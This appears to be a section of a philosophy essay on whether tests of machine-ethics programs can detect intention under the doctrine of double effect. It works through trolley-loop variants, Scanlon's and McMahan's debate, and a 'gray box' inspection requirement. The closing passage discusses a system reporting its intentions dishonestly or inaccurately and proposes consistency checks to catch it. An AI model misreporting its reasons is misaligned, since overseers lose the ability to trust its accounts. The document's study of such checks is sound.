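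The first and fourth rows are identical, but a program can apply the first criterion from only a description of the tracks, the people on them and what stops a trolley. It removes the collision and checks whether the five die, without representing an agent. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues phrase their version as a question the bystander asks himself, but his wishes don't affect the program's answer.

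The two rows match because every story in the table has the same kind of agent, someone who understands the layout and wants only to save the five. Such an agent's choice depends on the trolley hitting the man whenever the rescue does. The criteria can give different answers if the agent is mistaken or wants something else. A bystander who cannot see that the side track loops back would turn the trolley whether or not a man was on that track, even though the rescue depends on hitting him. If a bystander at the ordinary switch turns the trolley because he hates the man on the spur, his choice depends on the man's death, but the rescue does not. The usual test cases include neither bystander, so they cannot show whether a program that forbids the turn in the loop is responding to the agent's plan or only to the track layout.

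A verdict of "permissible" is even less informative, because it could come from a version of triple effect or from a program that only counts deaths. Of the three cases that Dietz Saldanha and colleagues ran, only the footbridge distinguishes the two, though the added shove should do so too. Even permitting the turn and forbidding the footbridge push is weak evidence that a program tracks intention, since the rule "never push a person" gives the same two answers.

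Philosophers also disagree about which verdict is correct. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) says that the intuition in favour of turning the trolley in the loop has always been alien to him, and that he can hardly distinguish the act morally from using the man on the footbridge. T. M. Scanlon shares Thomson's intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley. Berreby's rules therefore pass if the test is scored by McMahan's verdict and fail if it is scored by Scanlon's, while a program built to give Kamm's verdicts gets the opposite results.

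The label does not even show what the person who chose it thinks about intention. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon says turning the trolley is permissible, although it seems to him that the bystander intends it to hit the one person. Kamm also considers turning it permissible, but her reason is that she thinks the bystander does not intend the hit.

### Does intention belong to the act or the agent?

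Scanlon can permit the turn because he thinks double effect is wrong to base permissibility on the agent's intention. *Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon 2008) develops an objection that Thomson had also made, using the example of a pilot who can bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The blast will destroy both. A tactical bomber would want only the facility destroyed, and a terror bomber would want the children dead, but the movements and the immediate effects are the same. Suppose the pilot asks in advance whether he may drop the bombs. Double effect seems to imply that we should tell him it depends on what he would be intending. In the passage that McMahan quotes, Thomson exclaims, "What a queer performance this would be!" She thinks the pilot should look at the facts about the world rather than at his own intentions.

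*Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) summarises Scanlon's explanation that double effect confuses whether an agent may do something with whether he decided well, which depends on what he took to be a reason. If someone breaks a promise for profit, his greed is a fault in how he decided, but the act is wrong because he promised.

Scanlon treats the bombers in the same way. War permits some killing that would otherwise be wrong, but only for a military objective and with due care for civilians. Frightening the public is not such an objective, so a raid with no other justification is wrong whoever flies it. Scanlon argues in his paper with Dancy that a raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the country is permissible if and only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

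The loop is a problem for this approach too. Scanlon wants to explain why nobody may let a patient die for his organs, and he considers a rule that benefits to others from someone's death or injury can never justify an exception to the ban on killing. But the five in the loop benefit from the man's injury in this way, and Scanlon thinks the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley. He concludes that any defensible rule may have to be weaker and more complicated, but he does not say what it would be. So a tester who adopts his view has no more of a formula for labelling the loop than one who adopts double effect.

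If Scanlon and Thomson are right, a test that scores acts need not measure intention. Berreby's program would be no worse without a separate rule about intention, and a program that gave every correct verdict without representing any mental states would judge acts perfectly. Intention would need its own test. That test would still be useful, because Scanlon accepts that intentions have what he calls predictive significance. Someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt you may well go on to hurt you in other ways. Similarly, a system that turns the trolley in order to kill the man is less likely to act rightly in the next case than one that turns it to save the five, even if both acted rightly in this one.

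### What the defenders reply

McMahan responds to the pilot story by denying that anyone has to decide by introspection. A conscientious person usually doesn't settle on an intention until he has worked out what he may do, so before then he has none to introspect on. The terror bomber, however, already has a plan. He can ask whether he may drop the bombs for the purpose he has in mind, and McMahan says he may not.

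In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that he may give it to her. McMahan agrees that he may, but not with the intention of killing her. He adds that "permissible" has several senses, depending on whether one goes by the facts, the agent's evidence, or the agent's beliefs. Anyone who gives each test case a single label has to choose among these senses, but people usually don't notice the choice because the bystander in a trolley story knows all the facts.

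Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. If so, it makes no sense to require someone to act with a better intention. McMahan replies with the example of a man who could easily save a stranger but does not see her need as a reason to help. On Scanlon's principle, the man cannot choose to save her, so it would not be wrong for him to let her die. That seems a good reason to reject the principle. Lillehammer gives an example of an act that seems wrong because of the intention behind it. Someone tells your friends, in front of you, a true and embarrassing story about a talent competition, purely to humiliate you. It would be strange to say that this was permissible and that the only fault was in how the person decided to do it.

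McMahan also argues against critics who think that intention is too much a fact about the agent to matter to the victim. In one example, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could stop the murder, but you are not required to, because the recoil of your gun would break several of your bones. You then notice that the innocent man's organs could save several people and that the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the innocent man first. He dies when he would have died anyway. Most of these critics would say that you may let him die but may not kill him, though that too is a difference in what you do that leaves him no worse off.

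Other defenders think the critics have misdescribed the doctrine. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, uses the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it to state the doctrine without making permissibility depend on one agent's character. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* denies that double effect confuses judging acts with judging agents. Lillehammer and Karol Wołk object that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of the doctrine. Lillehammer points out that the traditional version sets four conditions that together make an act permissible, and only some of them concern intention.

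Moschella gives intention a more central place. In the natural-law theory she defends, someone who chooses an act adopts a proposal, which contains his end and every means he thinks he needs to reach it. What he chooses shapes his character in a way that an accepted side effect does not, and he controls it in a way that he does not control the results. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade proposes to absorb the blast, not to die. By the same reasoning, the bystander in the loop would propose to stop the trolley with the man's body, but not that the man die. A machine's plan could contain the same distinction, and a tester would then have to decide whether proposing the collision is bad enough for the machine to fail.

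The defenders therefore hold that a description of the tracks and the switch does not settle whether pulling the lever is permissible, because that also depends on the agent's plan. Two people could pull the same lever, one permissibly and one not, and a test that scores only the pull would misjudge one of them. Most defenders fill in the missing plan by assuming an ordinary rescuer, which is reasonable in a philosophy seminar but a poor assumption in a test meant to identify the system's plan.

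McMahan also doubts that an agent's bad intention has many implications for anyone else. He imagines a commander with two pilots for a justified raid on the facility. One would fly it for the right reason but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is an excellent pilot who would drop the bombs only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may still send him. Someone choosing between two automated systems could reason the same way, at least for a single task with known results. If the system will also handle other cases, its intention affects the results too, and the argument for ignoring it is much weaker.

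### One lever, three plans

"Tracking intention" can mean that a system recognises what other agents intend, or that its own conduct depends on what it would intend. Testing for either requires cases in which the act stays the same while the plan changes. Critics of double effect also ask for such cases. According to Moschella, Uwe Steinhoff objects that the standard pairs of cases differ in more than intention, and he sees no difference in permissibility when everything else is equal.

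*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes two driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. The second system has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Hitting the dog complies with double effect for the first system but not for the second, although both have the same options and, by stipulation, the same utility function.

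A system that likes killing dogs would presumably have utilities that reflect this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities alone don't determine intentions. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but they don't intend to win it because they know how unlikely that is. This shows that intention also depends on the perceived chance of success, but not that two systems with the same utilities, beliefs and options could have different intentions.

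The dog example also tests for the wrong thing, because the second system's goal is the death itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is easy to slip into comparing well-meaning agents with malicious ones, whereas double effect contrasts harm as a side effect with harm as a means to a *good* end. A program could detect cruelty perfectly without being able to distinguish a means from a side effect.

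The loop can supply a better set. In this version, a girl stands on the main track of Thomson's layout, between the switch and the five. If the trolley goes straight on, it kills all six. If it goes round an empty loop, it hits the five from the far side, and their bodies stop it before it reaches her. If the man is on the loop, it kills him and the six live. Three bystanders could each turn the trolley with the same outcome, though one cares only about the five, one cares only about the girl, and one wants the man dead. The table shows how each would respond to a change in the case, assuming none has any other aim.

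| Change | Wants to save the five | Wants to save the girl | Wants the man dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side track is empty from the start | has no reason to turn | turns | has no reason to turn |
| A rock will stop the trolley before it reaches the man | turns | turns | has no reason to turn |
| After the turn, the man starts to step off the track | has a reason to keep him there | has no reason to keep him there | has a reason to keep him there |

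The first two changes are enough to tell the three bystanders apart. A program that applies the causal criterion cannot distinguish them and forbids all three turns, because the tracks are the same in each case and saving the five still depends on the trolley hitting the man. HERA would also forbid all three if the hit counted as bad, whatever intentions its programmer listed. It is therefore better to ask a system directly whether the bystander intended the trolley to hit the man, and then whether he was allowed to turn it.

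Kamm and Otsuka disagree about one of the three answers, the one for the bystander who wants to save the five. A tester can avoid this dispute by using Kamm's extra push, where a gently diverted trolley would jump over the man. Suppose two bystanders push hard. One does it so that the trolley will hit the man and spare the five. The other is thinking only of the girl and does it to make sure the trolley clears the main track. On Kamm's view, the first intends the hit and the second does not, and Otsuka's reasoning about his own cases leads to the same answers. Neither bystander is malicious, so a system that gets both right has at least distinguished a means from a side effect by looking at the plan.

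### When the man steps off

The follow-up in the last row of the table can be put to a system at the switch as well as to one judging other people. It gives better evidence that a system intended the hit than that it didn't. If the system blocks the man's way, it intended him to be on the track. If it lets him go, it may never have intended the hit, or it may have intended it but have a rule against manhandling people. Liao raised this second possibility as an objection to reading too much into a refusal to push the man back.

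A tester can reduce this problem by making the follow-up milder. For example, the system might only have to leave a gate locked, or keep quiet when a warning would help the man escape. If the system unlocked the gate, a rule against pushing would not explain why.

McMahan describes a case in which the bystander has thrown the switch and then finds that she can free the man before the trolley arrives. In the ordinary switch case, she would clearly have to free him. In the loop, she needs his body to stop the trolley, but McMahan thinks she must still free him because she sent the trolley at him. He then finds it hard to believe that she was allowed to send it. Kamm, who permits the turn, also holds that a bystander who cannot move the five should help a man out of a trolley's path. So two philosophers who would label the loop differently agree that the bystander should free the man, whereas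 a program that counts deaths would leave him there.

The follow-up is therefore a fairer item to score than the loop, but it cannot show who is right about the loop. A system that frees the man could be applying either McMahan's principles or Kamm's.

### What the system has to expose

All these tests infer a plan from behaviour or from a written story. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* proposes looking inside the system as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want a layer of software that checks whether another system complies with double effect, rather as a verifier checks a program for errors. The other system could be a planner, a neural network or something else, as long as it meets what they call the gray box requirement. At any time *t*, a tester must be able to establish two kinds of statement about system *a*, if they are true:

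1. **Intentions.** $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\phi)$, that the system intends φ, or the negation of this.
2. **Prohibitions.** $\neg\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg\phi)$, that in situation σ the system has no duty to avoid φ.

Their test of intention uses the first, and their test of whether the act is forbidden in itself uses the second. The checker also needs a measure of how good or bad each effect is and a description of the world from which to work out what is a means to what.

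They sketch how two kinds of system might qualify. The first, a classical planner, receives an explicit goal, so they regard its intentions as trivially known. The second, a partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that acts on incomplete information to maximise a reward. The agent's only goal is the reward, and the model's states have no parts that could be called good or bad effects. They suggest breaking each state into variables and specifying goal states for the system to seek along the way.

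This is too little information for the loop case. The planner's goal would be that the five survive, and nobody disputes that the ordinary bystander intends that. Kamm and Otsuka disagree about whether the bystander intends the hit, which is an intermediate step and so doesn't appear in a list of goals. Read literally, the requirement does cover the hit, since φ can be any effect, but a planner could meet it only if it marked the hit as something to achieve or rely on. In the second kind of system, somebody adds the goal states to a model that had only a reward, so the checker may report the designer's description of the system rather than anything that guides its choices.

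Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's range runs from systems that a tester can inspect completely to black boxes, which take in information and put out actions. They say that nobody can verify a black box's compliance with double effect. A tester can ask it to state its intention in words, but they point out that the tester must then rely on the system to report its internal states honestly.

The system would have to be right about how it reached its answer, as well as honest. Most of Hauser's respondents could not explain their answers, though nobody supposes they were lying. A machine's account of why it turned the trolley could likewise be sincere and still have little to do with what caused it to do so.

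A tester can use the changed cases to check such a report. If a system says it turned the trolley to save the girl, it should also turn it when the side track is empty. If it doesn't, the report was probably false, whether or not the system meant to deceive anyone. The tester should present each version in a separate session, because Hauser's readers rarely judged the two stories differently when they saw both in one sitting, and a system that can see its earlier answers may do the same.
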